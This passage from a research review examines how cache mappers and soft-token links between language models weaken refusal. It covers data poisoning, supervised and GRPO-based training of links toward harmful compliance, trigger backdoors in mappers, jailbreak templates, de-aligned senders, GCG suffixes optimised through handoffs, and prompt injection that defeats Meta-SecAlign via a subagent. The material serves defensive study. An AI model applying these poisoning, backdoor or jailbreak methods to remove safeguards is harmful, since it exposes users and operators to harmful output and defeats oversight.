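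Individual cases show the same thing. The mapper that raised ASR the most left the Ministral receiver with a GSM8K score of 90.4%, slightly above its native 88.0%. The ridge mapper fitted on chat cut the Llama receiver's GSM8K score from 88.8% to 45.6%, but the receiver's ASR also fell. When Baser and colleagues refitted the Ministral ridge mapper for their work on defences, the receiver scored 86.8% on GSM8K instead of 73.6%, yet its ASR was still 10 points above native. Heavy damage to a receiver may even hide some of the loss of safety, because the HarmBench judge does not count vague answers as compliance.

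Some of the rises may occur because the receiver takes on the behaviour of a more compliant sender, since the smaller Qwen and Ministral models comply somewhat more than the larger ones. A receiver that only inherited the sender's behaviour, or mixed it with its own, should have an ASR between the two models' own rates. But in seven of the 13 settings where ASR rose significantly, it also ended up significantly above the sender's own ASR. The Llama results fall outside the expected range on both sides. The sender's ASR is 24.6% and the receiver's is 30.0%, but the handoffs produced values from 14.2% to 46.7%.

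ASR also rose significantly in 15 of 24 settings when the direction was reversed, with the larger model as sender and the smaller one as receiver. Only eight of the 24 settings involve Llama, so at least seven of the rises came from Qwen or Ministral pairs. In those pairs the sender had a lower ASR than the receiver, so a safer sender did not reliably protect the receiver.

Handoffs between model families can do more damage. Baser and colleagues tested three such pairs with SwaT, again fitting one mapper on web text and one on chat for each pair, and ASR rose significantly in four of the six settings. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, the mapper fitted on web text raised ASR from 28.8% to 61.7%. The receiver's MMLU score did not change, but its GSM8K score fell from 87.6% to 30.0%. Accuracy and safety can therefore fall together, and an operator who tested this mapper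 only on multiple-choice questions would have missed both losses.

A more plausible cause is the way researchers fit mappers. The fit reduces the average error over all keys and values in a sample of ordinary text, but refusal may depend on features of the cache that contribute very little to that average. A mapper could then reproduce the cache closely and still weaken those features, or occasionally strengthen them. Baser and colleagues' ridge mappers captured between 77% and 94% of the variation in the receiver's keys, so such errors are possible. This account fits the results but does not explain why Llama behaves differently from the other two families.

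Work on compressed caches supports the idea that small errors in a cache can remove refusals while barely changing the usual measures of quality. Serving software often saves memory by storing keys and values in fewer bits. This practice, called quantization, adds small errors to a model's cache without involving a second model. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

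### Reusing a cache without a mapper

In a mapped handoff, a different model encodes the prompt, and the mapper then adds its own errors. Reusing the cache directly, without a mapper, makes it possible to study the effect of the different model alone. Direct reuse works between variants of one base model, such as a chat model and a version fine-tuned for a particular job. Operators would also like to keep their stored caches when they update a model. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) examines this possibility for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

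*To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how safety shifts under direct cache reuse between variants of one base model. Baser and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own. The measurements used no mapper, so any shift in safety must come from the difference between the models' weights. Lin and colleagues treat the problem as an incompatibility between the two models and propose a correction, VReparo. They did not test attackers, or mappers between models of different sizes or families.

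The Meta-SecAlign control showed that a model's protection against prompt injection can depend on the model reading the text itself, and this work extends that point to refusal. An operator who replaces a model with a fine-tuned variant but keeps the old caches would therefore need to test refusal again with those caches, even if the new model refuses reliably when it reads the same prompts itself.

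## Training or poisoning the link to raise harmful compliance

Links trained only on mathematics weaken refusal even without an attacker, and someone who can influence the training can raise harmful compliance much further. Huzaifa and colleagues tested three attacks on their soft-token systems: training the links on harmful answers, mixing harmful examples into otherwise benign training data, and rewarding the system for complying with harmful requests without giving it any harmful answers to learn from. All three attacks changed only the links. The table gives the results, with the normally trained links as the baseline.

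| | Clean links | Poisoned data (about 10%) | Supervised on harmful answers | Reward-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful compliance** | | | | |
| Two-agent | 31.1 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Sequential | 31.7 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Mixture | 20.8 | 69.6 | 81.6 | 95.9 |
| Mean | 27.9 | 58.2 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| **MATH500 (%)** | | | | |
| Two-agent | 65.3 | 63.9 | 18.4 | 63.7 |
| Sequential | 59.5 | 44.1 | 25.7 | 68.7 |
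| Mixture | 76.8 | 32.0 | 47.9 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 46.7 | 30.7 | 71.0 |
| **GPQA-Diamond (%)** | | | | |
| Two-agent | 35.7 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| Sequential | 30.2 | 32.2 | 24.1 | 28.1 |
| Mixture | 43.2 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 36.4 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 33.6 |

### Supervised training on harmful answers

The supervised attack uses the same objective as ordinary link training but replaces the correct answers with harmful ones. Starting from the clean links, it minimises

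L(θ) = average of −log p(ỹ | q, z_θ(q))

over pairs of a harmful request q and an answer ỹ that fulfils it. Here θ stands for the parameters of the links, and z_θ(q) for the soft tokens they produce for that request. Huzaifa and colleagues took 3,000 such pairs from a public dataset.

The receiver takes part in this calculation without changing. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

The first factor measures how a small change to the soft tokens would alter the receiver's probability of writing the harmful answer. Computing it requires backpropagating through all the receiver's layers, so the attacker needs the receiver's weights. The second factor measures how each of the link's parameters, θ, affects the soft tokens. Training updates only θ. With several links in a chain, backpropagation also passes through the agents between them, which stay frozen too.

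Mean harmful compliance rose from 27.9 to 75.6, but the systems became much worse at ordinary tasks. Their mean MATH500 score dropped by more than half, to 30.7%. On GPQA-Diamond they lost about 8 points and ended at 28.5%, little better than the 25% or so that guessing among the four options would score.

The two-agent system's mathematics score fell the most, to 18.4%. Its receiver still gets every problem in words, and the same pair of models scored 51.5% when they communicated in text, so the attacked link seems to interfere with the receiver's own problem-solving rather than merely failing to help. This is not very surprising, because the harmful answers contain no worked mathematics and nothing in the loss preserves what the link did before. An operator who ran even a short mathematics test would know that something was wrong with such a link.

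### Poisoning the training data

A data poisoner can only add examples to the operator's training set. Huzaifa and colleagues added 212 harmful question-and-answer pairs to 1,904 mathematics examples, making about one example in ten harmful.

This was enough to double mean harmful compliance, from 27.9 to 58.2. The mixture system's score rose most, from 20.8 to 69.6, although it had been the safest of the three with clean links. A low score after benign training is apparently a poor predictor of how well a system will withstand poisoned data.

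Whether an operator would notice the poisoning depends on the system. The two-agent system lost only 1.4 points on MATH500, which they would probably dismiss as noise. The mixture system lost 44.8 points and ended up worse at mathematics than after training on harmful answers alone. Huzaifa and colleagues do not explain this result, which is surprising because nine-tenths of the poisoned training set was mathematics and the harmful-only set had none.

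They also varied the share of harmful examples in two of the systems.

| Share of harmful examples | Sequential: harmful compliance | Mixture: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| 10% | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 69.1 | 78.4 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Compliance rises steeply at first and levels off at around 20%, where it is about as high as after training on harmful answers alone (67.0 in the sequential system and 81.6 in the mixture system). In the sequential system, the score drops by 12 points between 20% and 40% and then climbs back by 11. This looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the extra poison, so the exact position of the peak means little. The scores at 10% differ by a few tenths from those in the main experiment.

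The lowest share tested was 10%, so we don't know whether a poisoner could succeed with less. The test also doesn't show whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters, because both rise together. Research on whole models suggests that the number may matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. If links behave similarly, an operator could not counteract 212 harmful examples by adding more mathematics to the training data. Nobody has tested this on links, though, and a backdoor is a narrower change than a general loss of refusal.

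### Rewarding compliance

The third attack needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. Huzaifa and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO on mathematics alone had produced their safest links, so the danger here comes from what the attacker chooses to reward.

The receiver writes a group of answers to each request, and training turns each answer's reward R into an advantage:

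A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to one request earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The differences from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −average of A · log p(y | q, z_θ(q))

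over the answers in the group, where the log-probability is averaged over the tokens of each answer. Minimising this makes the two better-rewarded answers more likely and the other two less likely, and the answer that earned 0.8 counts three times as much as the one that earned 0.6.

The gradient runs from the probability of each answer back through the frozen receiver to the soft tokens, and from there into the link, as in the supervised attack. It doesn't pass through the judge, because the rewards are fixed numbers by this stage. The gradient can be computed even though the receiver's answers are discrete tokens, because the calculation needs only the probabilities of tokens already chosen.

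Because the advantage is relative, the overall level of reward hardly matters. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 would give practically the same four advantages. Training can therefore push even a system that refuses nearly everything towards compliance, if some of its refusals are slightly weaker than others. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the request contributes nothing to training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that, in general, the method's training signal depends on how much rewards vary within a group.

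The attack does not rely on benign training having weakened refusal first. Huzaifa and colleagues also ran it from untrained links, with which the two-agent receiver almost always begins its response with a refusal. Harmful compliance still reached 79.6 in the two-agent system, 59.6 in the sequential system and 88.5 in the mixture system.

The reward for a harmful request is the sum of three scores, reduced for very short answers. The first is a judge model's rating of how fully the answer complies. The second, with the same weight, rewards answers in Latin script, and the third, with half that weight, rewards answers that use the main words of the request. Without the second and third scores, the link might drift towards producing gibberish that the judge rates highly. Training also interleaves mathematics questions with the harmful requests and rewards good solutions, which is meant to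 keep the system useful for harmless tasks.

The method has a precedent in single models. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to remove the safety training of whole models while largely keeping their usefulness. Microsoft (2026) reports in a post that one prompt, with no sample answer, was enough for the 15 models tested.

### High compliance with good accuracy

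The reward-guided attack raised average harmful compliance across the three topologies from 27.9 to 76.9, slightly above the supervised attack's result. The MATH500 mean also rose, from 67.2% to 71.0%.

Attacking the mixture system's links raised its harmful compliance from 20.8 to 95.9 but also improved its accuracy, so an operator choosing between the clean and attacked links by accuracy would pick the attacked ones. Its science score rose from 43.2% to 47.7%, and its mathematics score rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, which is what the same models score when they communicate in text.

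Reinforcement learning itself probably accounts for the gain in mathematics. When Huzaifa and colleagues used it on mathematics alone, the three systems averaged 71.5%, almost the same as after the attack. Harmful compliance in those benign runs averaged only 11.1. The two sets of links had different starting points, so the comparison is imperfect, but teaching the links to comply with harmful requests seems to have barely lowered the systems' mathematics scores.

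On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, mean accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, but it rose in the mixture system and fell from 35.7% to 25.1% in the two-agent system, which is no better than guessing. The attack trained on mathematics but not science, so it may have preserved accuracy only on the kind of task it rewarded. Testing on a subject outside the attacker's training data would have revealed the attack on the two-agent system, but not the one on the mixture system.

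In the sequential system, the reward-guided attack scored 53.6, lower than the 67.0 for supervised training. The gap was largest on AdvBench, where the reward-guided links scored 36.7 and the supervised links scored 68.5.

The StrongREJECT evaluator also served as the judge during training, so the links might have learned to raise its scores without making answers more harmful. This does not seem to have happened in the two-agent and mixture systems. The HarmBench classifier, which was not used in training, gave those systems scores at least as high on two of its three benchmarks. In the mixture system, it classified 97.0% of HarmBench answers as compliant, against a StrongREJECT score of 95.2. But in the sequential system, StrongREJECT gave the highest of the four benchmark scores, at 65.6. Without it, that system's mean falls to 49.6, still well above the clean links' mean of 30.5 on the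 same three benchmarks.

### The reward for ordinary tasks

Huzaifa and colleagues repeated the attack without the reward for mathematics and ran the full version on links that the supervised attack had already damaged. Each cell gives harmful compliance, then the MATH500 score.

| Topology | Clean start, harmful reward only | Clean start, both rewards | Damaged start, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
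| Two-agent | 96.2 / 41.8% | 81.3 / 63.7% | 95.6 / 43.4% |
| Sequential | 84.2 / 69.4% | 53.6 / 68.7% | 89.6 / 64.2% |
| Mixture | 73.3 / 77.2% | 95.9 / 80.6% | 92.1 / 65.6% |

In the two-agent system, the second reward produces the expected trade-off, lowering harmful compliance by 15 points but preserving 22 points in mathematics. In the sequential system, it lowers harmful compliance by about 31 points, and there was no loss in mathematics to prevent because scores improved even without it. In the mixture system, both measures were better for the attacker with the second reward than without it. No simple explanation fits all three cases, and looking for one is risky with a single training run for each.

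The mean of 76.9 is an estimate for one fixed version of the attack, and an attacker who tried several versions and kept the best could do better. The sequential system's score of 53.6 is not good evidence of resistance, because the same attack with only the harmful reward reached 84.2, with mathematics still almost 10 points above the clean links' score.

Further training that started from links damaged by the supervised attack gave harmful compliance of about 90 or more in every system. It also recovered between 18 and 39 points of the lost mathematics accuracy. In the sequential system, the final mathematics score of 64.2% was higher than that of the clean links. Poor accuracy after a supervised attack is therefore not a lasting obstacle for an attacker who can keep training.

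### Attacks on a single link

So far the attacker could change every link in the system. In practice, different suppliers might provide different links, so an attacker might control only one. Huzaifa and colleagues tested this case by using supervised training on harmful answers to change one link at a time, leaving the others clean.

| Topology | Link attacked | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
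| Sequential | None | 31.7 |
| Sequential | Planner to refiner | 62.2 |
| Sequential | Refiner to solver | 70.0 |
| Sequential | Both | 67.0 |
| Mixture | None | 20.8 |
| Mixture | Mathematics expert to summariser | 80.3 |
| Mixture | General expert to summariser | 78.6 |
| Mixture | Both | 81.6 |

In the sequential system, attacking only the last link did 3 points better than attacking both. That difference is too small to mean much, given how far scores moved in the poisoning test. Attacking the other link as well had no measurable benefit.

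The result for the first link is perhaps more worrying. Harmful compliance nearly doubled, even though this link's soft tokens go to the refiner, an untouched, safety-trained model, and the refiner's output then passes through a clean link to the solver. The refiner and the clean link gave only partial protection.

In the mixture system, where two experts send messages to a summariser, corrupting one link was almost as effective as corrupting both, so the clean message did not offset the corrupt one. An operator who combines links from several sources is therefore roughly as exposed as if every link came from the worst of them. Huzaifa and colleagues give no accuracy scores for these single-link attacks, so we don't know whether leaving the other links clean makes the attack harder to notice.

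### Model size, prompts and judges

The receivers in these experiments have 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies use for demanding work. The largest receiver had the highest compliance under all three attacks, so the results don't suggest that larger models are safer. However, each topology was tested with only one set of models, so the difference may come from the topology or the partner models rather than the receiver's size.

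Huzaifa and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The choice of test requests alone gives each four-benchmark mean a standard error of a little under 2 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a rise from 27.9 to 76.9, but they could explain the 1.3-point difference between the supervised and reward-guided attacks' means, so the ranking of those two attacks is uncertain.

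The wording of the prompts may also have raised the scores of both the clean and attacked systems. For harmful requests, the final agent's prompt includes an instruction to respond directly and completely, which a real system might omit. Because both systems use this wording, it cannot explain the difference between their scores.

No training request appears word for word in the four benchmarks, so the links did not just memorise the test, though this check rules out only exact matches. The training data and the benchmarks both consist of short, direct harmful requests in English and cover many of the same kinds of harm. The attacks transfer to new requests of that sort. It is an open question whether they would transfer to long conversations or, more importantly for agents, to harmful actions with tools.

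Finally, an answer that a judge marks as compliant may still be useless to someone trying to cause harm. One sample answer from the supervised sequential system is too muddled to be of use, though the paper labels it a successful attack. A small receiver that has lost most of its mathematical ability is probably also bad at giving harmful advice. This caveat applies least to the reward-guided mixture system, which kept its abilities.

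### Mappers with a hidden trigger

All three of Huzaifa and colleagues' attacks produce links that cause compliance with harmful requests in general, so an operator who tested a link on a few dozen such requests would notice. A backdoor avoids detection by this kind of test. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and does what the attacker chose whenever a particular trigger appears. Baser and colleagues poisoned the data used to fit cache mappers, which gave the mappers a backdoor that suppresses refusals.

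Their most detailed results are for the Qwen3 pair with the ridge mapper fitted on web text.

| | Clean mapper: ASR (%) | Backdoored mapper: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with the trigger | 20.8 | 38.3–49.2 |
| Requests without the trigger | 22.1 | 13.3–13.8 |

The ranges cover different strengths of poisoning. With the clean mapper, ASR is almost the same with and without the trigger, so the trigger has no effect of its own. With the backdoored mapper, the trigger roughly triples the rate at which the receiver complies.

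On harmful requests without the trigger, the backdoored mapper is safer than the clean one, so an operator who compared the two on such requests would choose the backdoored one. The usual checks would also do little to reveal the backdoor, because accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall, and the measure of how closely the mapper reproduces the receiver's own cache fell by only 0.02–0.03.

Backdoor strength varied among the other types of mapper. Across all three model families, backdoored ridge and MLP mappers reached an ASR of 46.7–77.1% with the trigger, compared with 10.0–38.3% for clean ones. Five of the six backdoored SwaT mappers reached 72.9–96.2%, compared with 28.8–46.2% for clean ones. SwaT is the most flexible of the four designs, which may be why it had the strongest backdoors.

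CacheBridge resisted poisoning best. It computes each receiver head from a small part of the sender's cache, and according to Baser and colleagues, each of these small mappings has too little capacity to absorb the poison without disturbing its normal output. Poisoning lowered GSM8K scores by at least 24 points with both Llama CacheBridge mappers and one of the two Ministral ones, which would reveal the attack. The design that reduces CacheBridge's storage needs therefore also makes it harder to corrupt unnoticed, though Baser and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically for it.

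Similar backdoors exist in models that combine images and text. These models also use a small trained component, often called a projector, to convert an image encoder's output into vectors that a language model can read. *FreqDoor* (2026) plants a backdoor by training only the projector, partly because the other components are much larger and take more resources to train. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also keeps the encoder and language model frozen and trains only the projector. It counts an attack as successful when the model outputs a fixed phrase, which is a narrower goal than removing the model's refusals. But the attacker has the same access in both cases, and these attacks suggest that the weakness is not limited to mapped caches.

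Baser and colleagues tested receivers with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so their results extend to somewhat larger models than Huzaifa and colleagues' do. There is little reason to expect still larger receivers to be safer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack succeeded more often on larger models with every method of poisoning the data. However, those researchers poisoned the training of whole models, and nobody has yet measured how receiver size affects backdoors in mappers.

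## Attacks that leave the link unchanged

An attacker who cannot alter the link may still exploit it. Baser and colleagues tested this with CHASM, a set of attacks on handoffs through ordinary cache mappers. They used the same 24 settings as in the tests without an attack, which combine three model families, four mapper types and two kinds of fitting text. In the main tests, the smaller model of each pair is again the sender.

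The baseline is again native inference on the same requests. To judge whether a difference in ASR could be due to chance, the researchers used the exact McNemar test, which looks only at requests whose verdict differs between native inference and the handoff. Suppose b answers changed from refusal to compliance and c changed the other way. If the handoff had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, so

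p = 2 · P(X ≥ max(b, c)), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

If 40 of 240 answers change, 30 towards compliance and 10 towards refusal, ASR rises by 8.3 points and p is about 0.002, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The verdicts are fairly stable. Changing the batch size changed the text of 64% of the handoff answers, but only 2.9% of the verdicts. Of the 797 comparisons that were significant at the 1% level under the HarmBench classifier, 782 also held under the second judge. However, the researchers did not check a sample of the handoff answers by hand.

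The table summarises the attacks that need no training, gradients or search. Gains are in percentage points above native inference.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak templates** | | | |
| Settings with a significant gain | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Largest gain | 57.2 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| **Repeated switching** | | | |
| Settings with a significant gain | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
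| Largest gain | 20.8 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| **De-aligned sender** | | | |
| Settings with a significant gain | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gains on HarmBench | 33.3–42.5 | 16.3–40.0 | 23.8–45.4 |
| Gains on StrongREJECT | 25.9–47.0 | 16.0–48.2 | 33.2–64.9 |

### Published jailbreak templates

For the attack that needs only an ordinary user account, Baser and colleagues took ten types of jailbreak template from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. These include requests to play a role or write an encyclopaedia article. They applied each template to the 159 HarmBench requests that come without context. The baseline is the receiver's response to the same templated request, so a template that already works natively doesn't count as a success for the attack.

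Ten templates in 24 settings gave 240 comparisons. ASR rose significantly in 93 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about six. After correction for testing ten templates in each setting, 79 of these rises remained significant. With the Qwen ridge mapper fitted on web text, role-play requests succeeded 54.7% of the time, up from 26.4% natively. The largest gain in each family came from the SwaT mapper fitted on chat.

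Testing a mapper with plain harmful requests would not have predicted these gains. The Llama SwaT mapper fitted on chat raised ASR by 5.4 points on plain requests but by 69.2 points with the most effective template. The Llama ridge mapper fitted on chat lowered ASR on plain requests but raised it for three templates, by up to 32.1 points. In the three settings where no template became more effective, the handoff also lowered ASR on plain requests, by 7.5 to 15.8 points.

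A possible explanation is that safety training teaches a model to recognise well-known templates, and this recognition depends on how the model represents the text. The mapped cache may carry the template's instructions without the features that the receiver would normally use to recognise it. The experiments do not test this directly.

### Repeated switching between models

Services can switch models while keeping a shared history. Qu and colleagues note that this history may contain retrieved passages and tool results as well as earlier turns. To test an attacker who triggers such switches, Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests and mapped the cache back and forth between models up to six times before the answer. They compared each chain with its final model working alone. Because they report the best result from six chain lengths, they required stronger evidence before calling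 it significant.

Switching raised ASR significantly in 16 of the 24 settings, by up to 38.8 points with the Ministral SwaT mapper fitted on chat. But a single handoff through that mapper had already raised ASR by 24.6 points. In those 16 settings, the best chain exceeded the single handoff by 4.2 to 19.6 points, about 9 on average. This comparison is rough, because the two models take turns at the end of the chain and picking the best of six lengths favours the attacker, but it suggests that much of the reported effect comes from the first handoff.

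The attack worked with every Ministral mapper. With Qwen and Llama, it worked through most of the mappers fitted on chat but only one of the eight fitted on web text, the Llama SwaT mapper. Baser and colleagues suggest that chains of the web-text ridge mappers damage the receiver's general ability before they weaken its refusals.

Repeated mapping also does a lot of damage in the settings where the attack succeeds. After three or more handoffs, every chain had lost significant accuracy on GSM8K, and after six, 16 of the 24 chains solved at most 10% of the problems. With either Qwen CacheBridge mapper, the GSM8K score fell from about 91% to 8.0% after three handoffs, while MMLU stayed at 71.2%. MMLU needs only one output token, so its score can stay high even when longer answers collapse. After several switches, an answer that a judge counts as harmful may therefore be of little practical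 use. The best chains often had only two or three switches, which limits the damage but does not prevent it.

The models generated no text between switches, so the effect of such text in a real session is uncertain. The tokens that a model computes itself might restore some of its own representation of the conversation and make refusal more likely, or they might add more history for the next handoff to distort. The results for models that reason at length before they answer are also uncertain, because the researchers switched reasoning off.

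Evidence on accuracy suggests ordinary conversations hold up better than these chains. Heo and colleagues tested conversations that alternated between two Qwen3 models. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered, the gap between its score with mapping and its native score widened by only 1.7 points from the first turn to the tenth. When the other model answered, the gap grew by about a third of a point per turn. They tested only this pair, in question-and-answer conversations, and did not measure refusals. Alabdulkareem and colleagues, who designed SwaT, tested only single handoffs and warn that caches degrade under repeated transfer.

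### A de-aligned sender

Replacing the sender is the most reliable of the attacks. Baser and colleagues replaced the safety-trained sender with a public de-aligned model of the same architecture and submitted plain harmful requests. They kept the receiver and the mapper they had fitted to the original sender. The attack success rate (ASR) rose significantly in all 24 settings on both benchmarks, by 16.3 to 45.4 points on HarmBench and 16.0 to 64.9 on StrongREJECT. With the same mapper, the de-aligned sender raised HarmBench ASR by 16 to 48 points more than the safety-trained one did. All these increases persisted under sampling.

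The receiver still refuses some requests that the sender would answer. One de-aligned Qwen sender answered 187 HarmBench requests that the receiver refused on its own. Through the handoff, the receiver answered 123 of them and still refused about a third. With another de-aligned version of the same model as the sender, the receiver answered 69 of 145 such requests and refused about half.

The receiver's hidden states help explain the rest. On the refusal-direction scale, where 1 is typical of harmful prompts, they scored about 0.72 when the receiver read the harmful requests itself, but between 0.20 and 0.41 when it was given a cache from a de-aligned sender. The sender's encoding of the request apparently produces a weaker refusal signal even before the receiver generates any text.

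A mapper can carry this difference, which is not very surprising because it also carries other things that nobody trained it to carry. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained a SwaT mapper only on English text, then used it to pass Chinese examination questions from a Qwen model to a weaker Llama model. The Llama model's score rose from 51.2% to 65.1%, close to the Qwen model's 69.7%. A readiness to answer harmful requests could transfer in much the same way as knowledge of Chinese.

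The attack does not seem to depend on a mismatch between the mapper and the new sender either. When Baser and colleagues replaced the original mapper with one fitted to the de-aligned model itself, ASR fell somewhat, from 57.1% to 49.2% for Ministral and from 51.7% to 48.3% for Llama.

Accuracy tests would give an operator little warning, because most of the accuracy loss also occurs when a mapper is used with a safety-trained sender. With a de-aligned sender, Qwen3-32B scored 76.8% on GSM8K, against 92.0% natively, and lost about 10 points on MMLU. With the safety-trained sender and the ridge mapper fitted on web text, it scored only about 2 points higher on each test than with the de-aligned sender.

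All the de-aligned models in these tests had lost their refusal behaviour through direct changes to their weights or hidden states. The tests did not cover senders that behave normally on most requests and misbehave on a few. An attacker might publish such a sender, and it would be harder for an operator to notice.

### Suffixes optimised through the handoff

The remaining jailbreak requires access to the weights of the sender, the mapper and the receiver. It adapts greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request to make a model more likely to comply. The suffix often looks like nonsense to a person.

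Let x be the request, s the suffix and y* an affirmative opening for the answer. Ordinary GCG minimises

L_native(s) = −log p(y* | C_R(x + s))

where C_R(x + s) is the cache the receiver computes when it reads the request and suffix itself. Baser and colleagues replace that cache with the one that arrives through the handoff:

L_handoff(s) = −log p(y* | M(C_S(x + s)))

Here C_S is the sender's cache and M is the mapper. Both formulas leave out the last prompt token, which the receiver processes itself. Both versions target only the opening of the answer. At each step, the search uses the gradient to estimate which token substitutions would lower the loss, tries some of them and keeps the best. In the second version, the gradient runs back from the receiver through the mapper and the sender to the suffix.

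Each test used 40 HarmBench requests that, without a suffix, the receiver refused both natively and through the handoff. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 65.0% of the requests against Qwen, 42.5% against Ministral and 37.5% against Llama. Optimising through the SwaT mapper fitted on chat raised these rates to 90.0%, 90.0% and 92.5%.

The attacker gained less from the other mappers. With the ridge, MLP and CacheBridge mappers for Qwen, the adapted attack's success rate stayed within 7.5 percentage points of ordinary GCG's. Across all 24 settings, the adapted attack did significantly better than ordinary GCG in 11 and worse in four, though never significantly worse. So access to the mapper's weights does not always help an attacker who already knows the receiver's weights.

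With only 40 requests, the tests could also miss moderate effects. If five more requests succeed and none of the others change, p is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is not significant. At least six more must succeed, so the smallest gain that can be significant is 15 points. For example, the ridge mapper fitted on chat raised success against Llama by 12.5 points, which is too small a gain to be significant whichever requests changed.

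The requests were all refused on both paths, so the results exclude answers that the handoff would have released without the suffix. But the receiver may refuse less firmly through a handoff, which would make its refusal easier for the suffix to overcome. Any advantage over ordinary GCG could therefore come from an easier target, a better search, or both.

Prompts found this way can be specific to the handoff. In a test with an added correction to the mapped cache, optimised suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests through the Qwen handoff but on only 5% when the receiver read the same prompts directly. An operator who tested such prompts on the receiver alone would wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

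### Prompt injection through a subagent

Unlike the attacks so far, in which a user asks for something harmful, indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is honest. Baser and colleagues tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the hardened Llama model they also used in their control without a mapper.

To train that model, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, put outside data in a separate input role, so that the model can tell it from the user's instruction. They then planted a second instruction in the data and gave the model two possible answers. The preferred answer y₊ carries out the user's task, and the rejected answer y₋ carries out the planted one. The model learns by minimising

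L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the model favours y₊ over y₋ more than the original did. In every training example, the model reads the prompt x itself, never another model's cache.

In the handoff test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama subagent read the task and the outside content, then returned its cache through one of the eight Llama mappers. The main agent, Meta-SecAlign-8B, answered from that cache. On the first benchmark, AlpacaFarm, the planted instruction asked for a fixed, harmless phrase, in eight variants across 208 examples. On the second, TaskTracker, the test used a sample of 3,000, and the planted tasks included coding requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks. The table gives the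 percentage of planted instructions that the main agent carried out.

| Who reads the content | Meta-SecAlign-8B: AlpacaFarm | Meta-SecAlign-8B: TaskTracker | Undefended Llama 8B: AlpacaFarm | Undefended Llama 8B: TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent itself | 0.4 | 2.1 | 34.7 | 24.8 |
| Undefended Llama 8B, no mapper | 31.9 | 19.7 | – | – |
| Subagent; ridge, web text | 29.7 | 12.4 | 41.6 | 20.6 |
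| Subagent; ridge, chat | 28.1 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| Subagent; CacheBridge, web text | 26.2 | 6.8 | 40.4 | 11.8 |
| Subagent; CacheBridge, chat | 12.5 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 19.1 |
| Subagent; MLP, web text | 27.3 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 19.2 |
| Subagent; MLP, chat | 1.9 | 20.1 | 3.2 | 31.5 |
| Subagent; SwaT, web text | 29.1 | 6.7 | 45.2 | 17.2 |
| Subagent; SwaT, chat | 44.2 | 17.6 | 54.0 | 26.4 |

With the SwaT mapper fitted on chat, the defended model carried out 44.2% of the AlpacaFarm injections, more than the undefended model did natively. On TaskTracker, injections succeeded three to ten times as often with the handoff as without it.

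In the control without a mapper, the defended model followed almost as many AlpacaFarm injections as the undefended model did natively. Letting the undefended model read the prompt removed about 92% of the protection on AlpacaFarm and about 78% on TaskTracker, so the defence depends mainly on how the defended model encodes the data.

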